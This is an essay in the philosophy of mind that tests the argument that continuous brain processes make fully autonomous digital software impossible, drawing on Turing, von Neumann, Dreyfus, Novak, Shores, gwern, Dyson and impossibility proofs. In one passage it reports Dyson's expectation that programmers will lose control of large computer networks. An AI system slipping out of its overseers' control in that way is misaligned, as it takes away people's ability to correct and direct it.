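# Do analog-digital differences make fully autonomous software impossible?

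## What does the argument claim, and what do its terms mean?

Proponents of the analog-digital argument in the philosophy of mind claim that no program can do everything a brain does, because the brain works by continuous physical processes while a digital computer works in discrete steps. Some conclude that software will never act wholly on its own, however fast the hardware and however good the programming. The debate is about as old as the electronic computer. Eliasmith (2000), in *Is the Brain Analog or Digital*, recounts that in 1951 the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, were already arguing over whether the brain is analog or digital. The debate now has practical importance because companies sell AI agents, programs that take a goal in ordinary language and carry out many steps toward it. If an argument of this kind is sound, these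 products have a limit that no engineering could remove.

### Three premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Human autonomy depends on continuous processes in the brain.
2. No digital computation can reproduce what those processes do as accurately as autonomy requires.
3. Nothing that fails to reproduce those processes can be fully autonomous.

The conclusion is that no software on a digital computer can be fully autonomous.

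A bookkeeper closes a company's accounts every month, deciding for herself which invoices to chase and finding the mistake when a total doesn't match. Even if her ability to do this depends on continuously varying voltages in her nerve cells, and no program can track those voltages closely enough to arrive at her decisions, it does not follow that no program can close the accounts. A pocket calculator adds a column of figures without copying what happens in a person's head when they add. A program might likewise do the whole month's work by a different method, and only the third premise rules that out.

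If the third premise holds but the second does not, a program could follow the voltages closely enough to do the accounts the way she does. If the first premise fails instead, there is no longer any reason to care about the voltages. Her work might depend only on which cells fire and how many times, which whole numbers can record. A program could then leave out every finer detail without losing anything the accounts need.

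The conclusion follows from the second and third premises once we know what "those processes" refers to. The first premise is needed to identify those processes, and it also provides most of the reason for believing the third premise.

### Continuous, analog and digital

A quantity is continuous if it can take any value within a range. A system is digital if it uses a finite set of distinguishable states, so that small physical variations within a state make no difference. Handwriting is digital because a sloppy A and a neat A are the same letter. A representation is analog if it uses one quantity to stand for another that it rises and falls with, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer does with temperature.

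Many writers use "analog" and "continuous" as synonyms, and Eliasmith does so explicitly. The philosopher Corey Maley thinks this is a mistake. In *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete* (2009), he separated the analog-digital distinction from the continuous-discrete one, and he has since used the number twenty-nine to explain how analog and digital differ. A digital computer writes the number in binary as 11101 and stores it as five voltages: high, high, high, low, high. An analog computer can store it as twenty-nine volts on a single component. To add two numbers, the digital computer works through the digits place by place, while the analog computer adds one voltage to the other.

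Nothing in that account requires the voltage to vary smoothly. Maley's plainest example is a clock whose second hand ticks. The hand moves in jumps, but its angle still grows with the time elapsed, so the clock is both analog and discrete. *Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley 2020) also describes analog computers of the mid-twentieth century, which sometimes contained a rotating contact that touched one wire after another and so made the voltage jump from value to value. Six volts still represented the number six. Other philosophers still define analog by continuity, and *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) notes that the word remains ambiguous, although historically it comes from computation by analogy.

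The first premise has to rest on continuity, because software can handle an analog representation that moves in steps. The ticking hand has sixty positions, and six binary digits have sixty-four combinations, so a digital machine can record every position without loss. Evidence that the brain is analog in Maley's sense does not establish continuity. When a nerve cell fires faster as a sound grows louder, its firing rate is an analog representation of loudness whether or not the rate varies continuously. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's (1999) remark that "the brain functions like an analogue computer" does not establish continuity either. Maley holds that the brain is probably an analog computer in the literal sense that it computes, though not by handling digits.

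Continuity also depends on the level of description. Eliasmith observes that electric charge comes in whole units at the quantum level, but scientists treat it as continuous at the level of the nerve cell. He also distinguishes discreteness in state from discreteness in time. A light switch is discrete in state because it has only two positions, but continuous in time because someone can flip it at any instant. Anyone who asserts the first premise has to say which brain quantity is continuous, and at what level its finer variations still affect what the person does.

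The voltages inside a digital chip are continuous too. When a wire in the chip switches from 0 to 1, its voltage passes through all the values in between. Engineers count one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, in the textbook case those near zero and those near five volts. They design the circuit so that the rest of it doesn't rely on the wire while the voltage is changing. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Eliasmith quotes, said the decisive property of a switching component is that it spends "only very little time transiently in the intermediate states".

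An AND gate, a circuit that outputs a 1 only when both its inputs are 1, shows the effect of this sorting. Inputs of 4.8 and 5.1 volts produce the same result as two inputs of exactly five. The gate draws a fresh output voltage from the power supply, so small deviations do not build up over millions of operations. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) write in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* that engineers build digital computers so that their analog properties don't affect the results. *Analogue Quantum Simulation* (2023) raises the question whether every computation is analog simply because it is a physical process. At the level of voltages, the answer may well be yes. But the brain and the chip could still differ in what they do with small variations. The first premise amounts to the claim that the brain uses the kind of variation that a chip discards.

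### Programs, Turing machines and simulation to a tolerance

A program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out on stored data. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) defines a digital computer as a machine with a fixed internal structure that solves problems by executing such instructions on binary values. The user of an analog computer wires together components that add, multiply or integrate until the circuit obeys the same equations as the system being studied, then lets it run without a list of instructions.

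The theory of digital computing goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary device now called the Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares that each hold one symbol from a finite alphabet, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule applies to one combination of state and symbol, such as "in state 3, reading a 1", and specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Turing also showed that a single machine, the universal machine, can simulate any other if the other machine's table is written on its tape. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with a limited tape. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can. A quantity is computable if such a procedure can calculate it to any desired precision. The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle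 is a further conjecture, about physics, that a universal machine can simulate every finite physical system.

Turing modelled his machine on the human computers of his day, who did calculations for a living. Maley (2022) points out in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* that they also used slide rules. Unlike a Turing machine, a slide rule represents numbers by lengths. But a Turing machine can still calculate the product of two numbers to more decimal places than anyone could read off a slide rule, so how a machine represents a quantity is a separate question from how accurate its answer is.

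Simulation to a tolerance concerns the closeness of the answer. It is a computation whose results stay within a stated error of the real system for a stated time, or match its statistics within a stated error. Ulmann and colleagues print a short program that serves as an example. The system is a quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to its size:

dx/dt = −x, with x = 1 at the start.

The difference in temperature between a cup of tea and the room shrinks continuously, roughly like this. The program cuts time into steps of 0.01. At each step it subtracts one hundredth of the current value, which multiplies that value by 0.99. After 100 steps, at time 1, it has reached 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, while the exact value is about 0.368. With steps of 0.001, the result is 0.3677, compared with an exact value of 0.3679. The program never matches the true curve exactly, but steps of 0.01 keep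 the error below 0.002 up to time 1, and cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as many steps.

The clause about statistics covers systems whose exact behavior nobody can predict. A program that simulates dice will not predict the next throw of a real die, but it can produce sixes one time in six.

The second premise therefore has to claim that every digital approximation of a continuous process, at any step size, falls short of what autonomy requires. It is not enough that the approximation is inexact. Nobody disputes that digital machines approximate continuous processes, and Maley takes this as evidence that analog and digital machines work differently. Testing the premise requires knowing the tolerance, meaning how much error the brain's processes could absorb before a person could no longer run her own affairs.

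### Two senses of autonomy

The conclusion depends just as much on what "autonomous" means. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, reviewed how the word is used in artificial life, the field that tries to build lifelike systems, and found two groups of uses. One group concerns how a system behaves, and the other concerns how it is organized, in particular whether it produces itself.

Working autonomy is a matter of behavior. It means doing long, open-ended work, including choosing steps and recovering from errors, without human direction or correction. Roboticists usually ask for less. Froese and colleagues cite one design rule under which an autonomous agent must function "without human intervention, supervision, or instruction", and they remark that many artificial agents meet it almost trivially. A thermostat, for example, meets it. The bookkeeper's month is a much harder test.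 Since working autonomy comes in degrees, "fully autonomous" has to mean something like able to manage unaided the length and variety of work that a capable person manages unaided.

A system has biological autonomy if it produces and maintains itself and has goals that arise from doing so. A living cell makes its own proteins and fats, assembles them into a membrane, and uses the membrane to maintain the conditions it needs to make more. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that an organism's most basic goal, to stay alive, arises from this activity and that nobody assigned it. He grants that algorithms can have "a certain degree of autonomy", meaning they can select among tasks without direct human intervention, but he insists that their goals always come from outside.

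A system can have biological autonomy without working autonomy, or the reverse. A bacterium has biological autonomy but cannot keep a company's books. A program that kept those books for years without help would have working autonomy, even though it made none of its own parts and the owner gave it its goal. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) makes much the same distinction, with self-driving cars as an example of behavioral autonomy.

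If the conclusion is about biological autonomy, the third premise is easier to defend, but the conclusion then leaves open how much work software could do unaided. The contrast between continuous and digital also supports this conclusion less than one might expect. Jaeger's case rests on self-manufacture, the way organisms join the symbolic to the physical, and their need to cope with ill-defined problems, none of which is a claim about continuity. *A Matter of Time* (2026) also ties agency to self-production, and it treats the required organization as independent of material, so a synthetic, nonliving system could qualify.

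### From minds to autonomy

Most proponents write about intelligence or consciousness, which are different properties from autonomy. Intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems. Some definitions of it include autonomy. Jaeger's list of what general intelligence requires, for example, includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". Consciousness is subjective experience, such as how a scraped knee feels. According to Eliasmith, the physicist Roger Penrose argued that animals perform functions no digital machine can compute and that digital machines will therefore never be conscious. Campero and colleagues, who write about consciousness rather than autonomy, include the need for analog processing among fourteen objections to digital consciousness. They class it with the objections that, if sound, would make digital consciousness strictly impossible. Dreyfus's remark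 was about how the brain processes its physical inputs.

George Dyson, a historian of technology, is unusual in writing about control. In *The Third Law* (2019), he says that nature uses digital coding for genes but relies on analog computing in nervous systems "for intelligence and control", and that in digital machines "little real autonomy has been observed". But he expects large networks of digital computers to behave collectively as analog systems, and warns that their programmers will lose control of them. He does not conclude that machines must stay under direction.

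If the argument is that digital machines lack consciousness, a proponent has to add that nothing can do long, open-ended work unaided without it. An autopilot holds a course for hours and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious, so the proponent has to explain where consciousness becomes necessary between the autopilot's work and the bookkeeper's. If the argument is about intelligence, the proponent has to add instead that such work requires the particular kind of intelligence that digital machines supposedly lack, and that no other competence would be enough.

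The first premise is mainly a matter for neuroscience, which studies how finely the brain's signals carry information and how much of their variation is noise. The second premise raises several questions, including how closely a digital machine would have to match a nervous system, which Turing addressed in his 1950 reply. The questions of principle are whether a continuous machine can compute what a digital one cannot, and whether chaos puts the brain beyond digital simulation. The practical questions are whether anyone could obtain the model that a simulation needs, and whether a digital substitute for a brain would take too many resources to run. A discouraging answer to either practical question would not prove that no digital computation can do the job. The third premise depends on whether a simulated process acts or only describes acting, and on what software agents that copy no brain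 can already do by themselves. A proof of impossibility would have to establish all three premises, using "autonomous" in the same sense throughout.

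## Where does the argument come from, and how did Turing answer it?

Alan Turing (1950) answered a version of the argument in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", a paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to settle, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and must decide which is which. The machine does well if interrogators are wrong often enough. Turing then considered nine objections to the idea that a digital computer could play this game well, the seventh of which concerns continuity in the nervous system.

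According to the objection, a small error about the size of the impulse entering a nerve cell may make a large difference to the size of the outgoing impulse, so nobody should expect a machine that moves in discrete steps to mimic the nervous system. Turing conceded most of what the first premise says about the brain, writing that "the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine." He disputed the second premise, that no digital computation can reproduce what the continuous processes do.

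### The differential analyser and pi

Turing asked his readers to think about a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser. This was a calculator that represented quantities by the turning of shafts and solved equations by letting the shafts drive one another. Some analysers typed out their answers, so one of them could take part in the game. Suppose the interrogator asks it for the value of pi, which is about 3.1416. Turing conceded that a digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would type. But the computer could choose at random among reasonable answers, with probabilities such as these:

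| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Over a hundred requests, the computer would type 3.14 about fifty-five times and 3.12 about five times, and its average answer would be close to 3.141. If a real analyser makes errors of this size and frequency, its hundred answers will look much the same. The two lists won't agree line by line, but if the analyser's errors are random, neither will two lists from the same analyser. An interrogator therefore can't reasonably expect the computer to give the analyser's exact answer, since the analyser can't reliably repeat that answer itself.

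This is simulation to within a statistical tolerance, like the program that throws sixes one time in six. It shows that an observer who sees only a machine's answers can be unable to tell that it is continuous inside. Typed answers help hide the difference, because a shaft can stop at any angle but the typewriter prints 3.14 or 3.15 and nothing in between. The bookkeeper's finished work also consists of words and figures.

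### What the example leaves open

Turing put "(say)" after his probabilities because he had made them up. To imitate a particular analyser, one must find out how often it gives each answer. That is easy for pi, since one can ask a few hundred times, but a person hardly ever faces the same situation twice. A page later, Turing illustrated the difficulty with a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried. A program that imitates a brain might therefore exist without anyone being able to find it. The philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have built a case against artificial intelligence on the lack of a model for imitating the brain.

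Turing's example also treats the answers about pi as independent of one another. If the analyser's parts warmed up during the afternoon and its answers crept upward, a computer that drew each answer afresh would match the proportions but not the order, and an interrogator who kept a list would notice. A programmer could easily add the drift, but a month of bookkeeping is harder to imitate because what the bookkeeper does on the twentieth depends on what she did on the third. A program that wrote off debts and sent reminders in the right proportions, but to the wrong customers, would be useless. To imitate her, a program has to get the odds of each decision right given everything that came before. Turing's example gives no reason to think a digital machine couldn't do this, but it doesn't show that one could.

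The reply also does not match the objection, which began with small errors that have large effects, whereas the analyser's errors stay below one percent. A separate argument from chaos concerns systems in which small errors keep growing. In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, Highfield (2026) directs this argument at claims of machine consciousness.

Turing said his reply holds "if we adhere to the conditions of the imitation game", which judges behavior alone. Someone who believes the third premise, that nothing can be fully autonomous unless it reproduces the brain's processes, will say that the computer only looks like an analyser. Turing did not plan to reproduce those processes or track individual nerve cells. He guessed that a program of about a billion binary digits could play the game, and estimated that sixty programmers working at his own rate of a thousand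 digits a day could write it in fifty years. To save labor, he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it.

The seventh objection concerns thought, or the behavior that Turing accepted in place of it. The objection in his paper that comes closest to autonomy is Ada Lovelace's. Writing in 1842 about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, she said that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered her without mentioning continuity. He said that machines often surprised him, and that if any discrete-state machine could originate something, Babbage's engine could mimic that machine, given enough storage and speed, because the engine was universal. He was right to keep the two objections separate, because a differential analyser is continuous but shows no initiative.

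### Von Neumann's mixed machine

John von Neumann, for whom the standard design of the digital computer is named, took up the comparison a few years later. Yale invited him early in 1955 to lecture the following spring, according to his wife Klara's account, reproduced in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*. He planned a manuscript that would cover the subject more fully than a week of lectures allowed. It appeared in 1958, after his death, as *The Computer and the Brain*.

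Von Neumann started from the nerve pulse, which a cell either sends or doesn't. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) quotes him as treating the presence of a pulse as the binary digit 1 and its absence as 0, and as saying that the nervous system has "a prima facie digital character". The words "prima facie" are a real qualification, because von Neumann thought that the message lies in how frequently the pulses come, and a frequency can vary smoothly. The contents list of the third edition of *The computer & the brain* (von Neumann 2012) includes a section called "Digital and analog parts in the nervous system".

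He also thought that the nervous system does its complicated work with rather low precision. An error can distort a number far more when the number is written in digits than when it is carried by a pulse rate. If a computer loses the first digit of 11101, it reads thirteen instead of twenty-nine, whereas if a nerve fiber that sends a hundred pulses a second drops one of them, the rate is off by one percent.

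Proponents can cite von Neumann for the claim that the brain is not a digital computer of the kind he designed. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who introduced the second edition, stressed the analog side of his account. But von Neumann was asking how the brain computes, not arguing that machines could never think or act for themselves. His remark about precision counts against the second premise, since a system that works with rough values is easier to match than one that needs exact values.

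### Dreyfus and the biological assumption

Hubert Dreyfus turned the comparison into a criticism of artificial intelligence. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he listed assumptions that he thought AI researchers had adopted without evidence. One, which he called the biological assumption, was that the brain processes information in discrete operations, with neurons acting somewhat like on/off switches. Dreyfus objected that although a neuron's pulse may be all or nothing, much else about how neurons work is not.

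He was defending the first premise, or at least its claim about the brain, and his argument was about intelligence. If he was right, researchers could no longer base their optimism on the idea that the brain is a digital computer, so another digital computer should be able to do the same job. But digital computers might still be able to do it by another method.

Topper (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Possible?*, reconstructs a stronger argument from a passage and a footnote in the book's later edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*. A planet follows its orbit without solving the equations that describe the orbit, and a soap bubble takes the shape with the least surface without calculating any areas. Perhaps the brain likewise produces intelligent behavior by being the physical thing it is. If so, we couldn't infer from the existence of intelligent brains how hard it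 would be to compute what they do. Topper allows that a machine could in principle simulate the physics, but doing so atom by atom would mean simulating trillions of cells with trillions of atoms in each.

The argument grants that a detailed enough simulation would behave intelligently, but gives a reason to doubt that the computation required is feasible. Topper eventually gives up the argument because he decides he has no clear idea what it means for a bubble to get its shape without computing.

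On Topper's reading, Dreyfus objected that researchers treated the computability of intelligence as an axiom rather than an empirical hypothesis. He did not claim to know that the hypothesis was false. His evidence was the record of programs built from explicit facts and rules, such as Cyc, a project to type common sense into a database as millions of separate statements. Such a program slows down as it gains facts, because it has more to search, while a person who knows a subject well usually remembers things about it faster. This is a fair objection to Cyc but a weak one to digital machines in general, since a neural network trained on examples runs on the same chips and doesn't look up its answers in a list of facts. If the question is empirical, as Dreyfus wanted, the success of such networks has to count as evidence, and Topper suggests it may be a reason to look on the hypothesis more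 favorably.

### Wilkes, Novak and the accuracy of nerve cells

In August 1992 Maurice Wilkes, who had built at Cambridge one of the first stored-program computers, published an article on the prospects of artificial intelligence in *Communications of the ACM*. The computer scientist Gordon Novak replied in the December issue. According to Novak's summary, Wilkes held that digital computers cannot simulate the operation of the analog brain, which is the second premise applied to intelligence.

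Novak observed that the brain is partly digital, since neurons fire in discrete spikes. His main point was that Wilkes had assumed the brain can use unlimited analog accuracy, which no organism could safely depend on. Neurons work differently as body temperature changes over the day and as nutrient levels in the blood change between meals. People remain intelligent even as they lose neurons with age, and when they are tired, hungry or have had a few drinks. Novak wrote that the parts of the brain seldom hold steady to two digits, while an ordinary digital calculation carries at least six.

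This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a person's decisions depend on the tenth decimal place of a voltage, since a cup of coffee would change that digit and she could still do the accounts. It doesn't fully settle how much detail a simulation needs, though. A radio whose volume drifts slowly during a concert still delivers every note, because the music is in the quick changes. A neuron's average level might likewise drift by several percent while small, fast differences continue to carry information. Whether they do depends on the noise floor, the size of random variation below which differences in a signal can't be told apart, and researchers have to measure that in real neurons. Carrying six digits at each step also doesn't guarantee six correct digits at the end of a long calculation. Novak's figures make the second premise look unlikely, but they do not refute it.

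### Shores and the uses of noise

Corry Shores, then a graduate student, tried to reverse the point about accuracy in a paper of about 2011. The paper was about whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as it would. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had published a roadmap for it in 2008. They answered the worry about continuity much as Novak had, arguing that every analog device is noisy, so it has no advantage over a digital machine whose steps are smaller than the noise.

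Shores replied that noise can be useful, citing a 1991 experiment in which A. F. Murray trained a neural network to recognize vowels. Such a network learns through many small changes to its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Murray found that storing the weights with too few digits made learning worse, while analog noise of around 20 percent made it better. He attributed the difference to the size of the smallest possible change. Suppose a weight can move only in steps of 0.01 and the training procedure requires a change of 0.002. The machine rounds the change to zero, so after a hundred such changes the weight is where it started. An analog weight would have moved by 0.2. Noise makes its value inexact at any one moment, but the errors average out over time.

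Shores concluded that continuous noise may be necessary for emulating a brain. The writer gwern answered him on the forum LessWrong, in a post that shares the paper's title, *Misbehaving Machines*. Murray's network apparently used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and gwern's remedy was to use more bits. That works for the example above, since a 32-bit number covering the range from −1 to 1 has steps smaller than a billionth. A programmer could also keep the coarse steps and round at random, so that a change of 0.002 becomes a full step of 0.01 one time in five. A hundred changes then move the weight by 0.2 on average, as in the analog case. Murray had good reason to prefer analog noise to crude rounding, but digital machines don't have to round crudely. Gwern also appeals to a "quantized universe" in which only so much precision exists, but the reply doesn't need this claim, because noise limits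 useful precision even if space and time are perfectly smooth.

Shores also worried that the brain's noise is "wild". In wild randomness, extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts, and one event can affect others long afterward. An emulation with its own wild noise might diverge from the person it copied. Gwern pointed out that statisticians work with many distributions besides the bell curve, and that anyone who distrusts random numbers generated by a program can attach a physical source of them. A strict proponent of the argument could object that this makes the computer a hybrid machine, but would then have to explain what a person can do with true randomness that she couldn't do with a good imitation of it.

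As gwern noted, a copy can drift apart from the original without any noise. Before someone copies his brain, a man might resolve to take up a religion if a digit he remembers is a 1 and to become an atheist if it is a 0. If the copying gets that digit wrong, the man and his copy will lead quite different lives.

Shores was writing about minds and personal identity, and he presented his doubts as possibilities for emulation research to test. Those doubts matter much less for autonomy. A copy of the bookkeeper that made different choices from hers would be a poor copy, but it could still run its own affairs. A commenter on *Misbehaving Machines* wrote that analog processes might matter for some purposes, but not if all you want is to hire an effective engineer.

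### Dyson on control, Stewartson on infinite resolution

George Dyson comes closest of these writers to discussing autonomy, because he writes about control. He defends a version of the first premise, that nervous systems are analog computers that learn to control their own behavior and, as far as they can, their surroundings. He illustrates the analog method with a piece of string. To find the middle of a road, you can measure its width with a tape measure and halve the number, which gives an answer to the nearest increment on the tape. Or you can lay a string across the road and fold it in two, which involves no increments. But string stretches, and a person folding it will miss the exact middle by some small amount, so a tape measure with fine enough marks will be just as accurate.

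Dyson does not hold the second premise, and his examples are evidence against it. One is a traffic map that drivers consult in exchange for reporting their speed and position. The map soon directs the traffic it was meant to record, without anyone controlling it. Dyson counts such a system as analog because the overall flow of bits matters, much as the flow of electrons matters in a vacuum tube. The system is analog in Maley's sense, but nothing in it has to be continuous, since a count of bits or cars is a whole number. If this is the sort of analog computing that produces control, digital processors can produce it, though in this case they also need drivers and roads.

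The popular version of the argument is bolder. In October 2026 the newsletter writer Jim Stewartson posted a reply to Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies current AI. Hinton had said that a digital computer can run a simulation of any theory about the brain, except one that relies on quantum effects. Stewartson called this false. He wrote that when you convert something to bits, however many you use, "you lose the infinite resolution of reality". He concluded that no digital computer will ever be truly intelligent, much less conscious, and that the future of AI is analog. His main claim is the second premise in its strongest form. He adds a version of the third, that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. He doesn't mention autonomy, so his argument still lacks a step from true intelligence to unsupervised work.

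A finite string of bits can't record every decimal place of a continuous quantity. For that to matter, the brain would have to use the places left out, and Novak's example of tired, hungry and slightly drunk human beings is as much of a problem for this idea as it was in 1992. Stewartson also says there is no reason to believe that the brain is computable. Even if he were right, that wouldn't prove the brain isn't computable.

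Stewartson's hopes for analog computers make the difficulty worse. An analog chip built to copy a brain would match it only approximately, because no two physical devices agree to infinitely many decimal places. If losing those places destroys intelligence, the analog copy fails along with the digital one. Stewartson could answer that an intelligent machine needs infinite resolution but not the brain's exact values. He would then be giving up the demand for an exact copy, and he would need to name something that the extra decimal places let a brain or an analog chip do.

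## What would a proof of impossibility have to show?

Stewartson wrote that no digital computer will ever be truly intelligent. His claim could be based on a contradiction, a law of physics, a lack of computing power or a lack of ideas, and people use the word "impossible" for all four.

Some things are impossible because their description contradicts itself. There is no largest whole number, because adding one to any whole number gives a larger one. Other things can be described without contradiction, but a law of physics forbids them, such as a signal that travels faster than light. Others would take more time or material than anyone could ever get. A computer with a million on/off parts has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number about three hundred thousand digits long, and no machine could step through them all before the stars burned out. A thing may also be impossible only with present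 methods, as airplanes were in 1850.

A limit is fundamental only if exceeding it would involve a contradiction or break a law of physics. Whether a task takes more resources than are available often depends on the method. For example, adding the whole numbers from one to a trillion takes about a trillion steps if you add them one at a time, but only three with the formula n(n + 1)/2.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Landgrebe and Smith call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. They argue that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems one would have to model to build it. This limit may be fundamental if no adequate mathematical description exists, but it belongs to present methods if one exists and mathematicians don't know how to find it. Landgrebe and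 Smith therefore need an argument that covers future mathematics as well as today's. Because their claim is about intelligence, they would also need a further argument to show that fully autonomous software is impossible.

### Two limits that hold

Some programs finish and others run forever. A checker that could always tell which would be very useful to programmers. Suppose someone has written one, called H. It reads any program together with its input and always answers correctly, "stops" or "runs forever". Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, sketch the standard proof that H cannot exist:

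1. Write a program Q that contains H. When Q receives the text of a program P, it asks H whether P would stop if P received its own text as input.
2. If H answers "stops", Q goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", Q stops at once.
3. Give Q its own text. If Q stops, H must have answered "runs forever". If Q runs forever, H must have answered "stops". H is wrong in both cases.

Since H was supposed never to be wrong, no such program exists. Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing never discusses halting there. He designed his machines to run forever, and proved that no program can decide whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, because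 the symbol-printing problem and the halting problem are easy to translate into each other.

The proof is convincing partly because it rules out something exact, a single program that is right about every program and every input. It doesn't rule out a checker that is right about many programs, and such tools have proved that certain Windows driver routines always finish. The proof also assumes that programs have unlimited memory. A machine with limited memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and loop forever, so a larger machine could in principle find out which by watching for a repeated state. Most importantly, the proof assumes nothing about how H works, so it covers checkers that nobody has invented yet.

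A proof that computers can't do something doesn't show that people can. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that prints another digit whenever it finds a new pair of twin primes, which are primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. Nobody knows whether the program will ever print its last digit.

The ban on perpetual motion comes from physics. According to the second law of thermodynamics, heat never passes from a colder body to a hotter one without some other change. It follows that no engine running in repeated cycles can take heat from a single source and turn all of it into work, so a ship can't power itself just by cooling the sea. An engine that runs between a hot body and a cold one can turn at most this fraction of the heat into work:

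1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature), measured from absolute zero.

An engine running between 500 and 300 kelvins can be at most 40 percent efficient. Suppose one were 50 percent efficient. In each cycle it would draw 80 joules from the hot body, do 40 joules of work and release 40 joules into the cold body. That work could run an ideal 40-percent engine backward as a refrigerator, taking 60 joules from the cold body and delivering 100 to the hot one. Altogether the cold body would lose 20 joules and the hot body would gain 20, with no other change, which would violate the second law. The arithmetic is the same whether the better engine runs on steam, gasoline or something not yet discovered.

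This limit rests on observation rather than logic alone, though the observations are about as solid as any in science. Its exact terms also account for apparent exceptions. Some clocks wind themselves from changes in air pressure and run for years, but they take their energy from the weather. *no go theorems* (2013), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, calls it crucial to determine exactly what an impossibility result rules out.

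### Proofs that proved less than they seemed to

In 1932 von Neumann claimed to have proved that nobody could complete quantum mechanics with hidden variables, extra quantities that would determine what the theory leaves to chance. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, describes the responses. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that von Neumann had assumed something equivalent to his conclusion, but two physicists still called von Neumann's answer "rather decisive" in 1963. Three years later John Bell showed that the formal proof didn't justify the informal conclusion, and scholars still disagree about what the proof does establish.

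A 1967 result by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula had a similar history. Particle physicists had hoped to combine the symmetries of space and time with the symmetries that relate different kinds of particle. Coleman and Mandula seemed to show that the two could coexist but not be combined. But they had assumed one kind of algebra for describing symmetries. Within a few years, three groups combined the two using a more general kind of algebra, though none had set out to get around the theorem.

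Dardashti concludes that an impossibility proof shows that a goal conflicts with a set of assumptions, but not which of them to give up. He adds that ruling out one goal need not rule out a weaker one. For instance, physicists can rule out replacing quantum mechanics with a theory in which causes act only locally, but this doesn't show that an ordinary computer can't reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. Likewise, a proof that no program can be an exact copy of the bookkeeper's brain would not rule out inexact copies.

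Arguments about AI can also fail because of a hidden assumption. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that building AGI by machine learning would take an unmanageable amount of computation. Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The abstract and introduction of van Rooij's paper concern learning from a set of situations paired with behaviors, but the proof in the appendix lets these pairs follow any pattern that a computer can quickly generate. Human behavior may follow a pattern that is much easier to learn, so a proof that no method can learn every such pattern wouldn't show that a machine can't learn human behavior.

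### What the analog-digital argument has to supply

To meet the standard of the halting proof, or of the proof about engines, a proponent of the analog-digital argument would need:

1. a testable definition of autonomy that human beings meet;
2. a physical quantity in the brain whose fine values change what a person does;
3. a proof that no simulation to a tolerance is good enough;
4. a reason why a hybrid machine, a digital computer with analog components, would not escape the limit;
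5. a reason why no machine of any other design could be autonomous.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that claims about AGI are undefined until the speaker states the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to judge the results and what resources the machine may use. Claims that fully autonomous software will exist, or that it can't, need the same details. A definition might require twelve monthly closings in a row, on time, with no more mistakes than an auditor would accept. The bookkeeper could meet that standard. If the definition also forbade her to ask anyone a question, she would fail in the first week, because she has to ask the warehouse whether a delivery arrived. Since people share this limit, it can't be due to being digital.

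The definition must also allow for a test. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, imagine a patient with a chip in place of part of the brain. The chip processes information exactly as the tissue did, so the patient behaves as before and still reports being conscious. No experiment could support the claim that the patient is no longer conscious. A critic could make a similarly untestable claim about autonomy. If a program kept a company's books for ten years without help and the critic said it still lacked "real" autonomy, the critic would no longer be talking about working autonomy.

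Klatzmann and Doerig also insist that one has to show that a difference between brains and computers matters, not just that it exists. For autonomy, that requires a prediction. A proponent might predict that the bookkeeper could no longer manage her work if every voltage in her nerve cells were rounded to the nearest thousandth of a volt. Predicting only that she would phone a different late payer first wouldn't be enough, because two competent bookkeepers will also differ about that.

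A proof that digital simulation can't produce autonomy has to specify how much error autonomy can tolerate. If it can tolerate some, however small, the proof must show that no digital computation can reproduce the brain's behavior, or its statistics, within that margin. Requiring an exact match would rule out every simulation, but autonomy doesn't seem to need one, since a bookkeeper's brain tomorrow won't exactly match her brain today and she will still be able to do the accounts.

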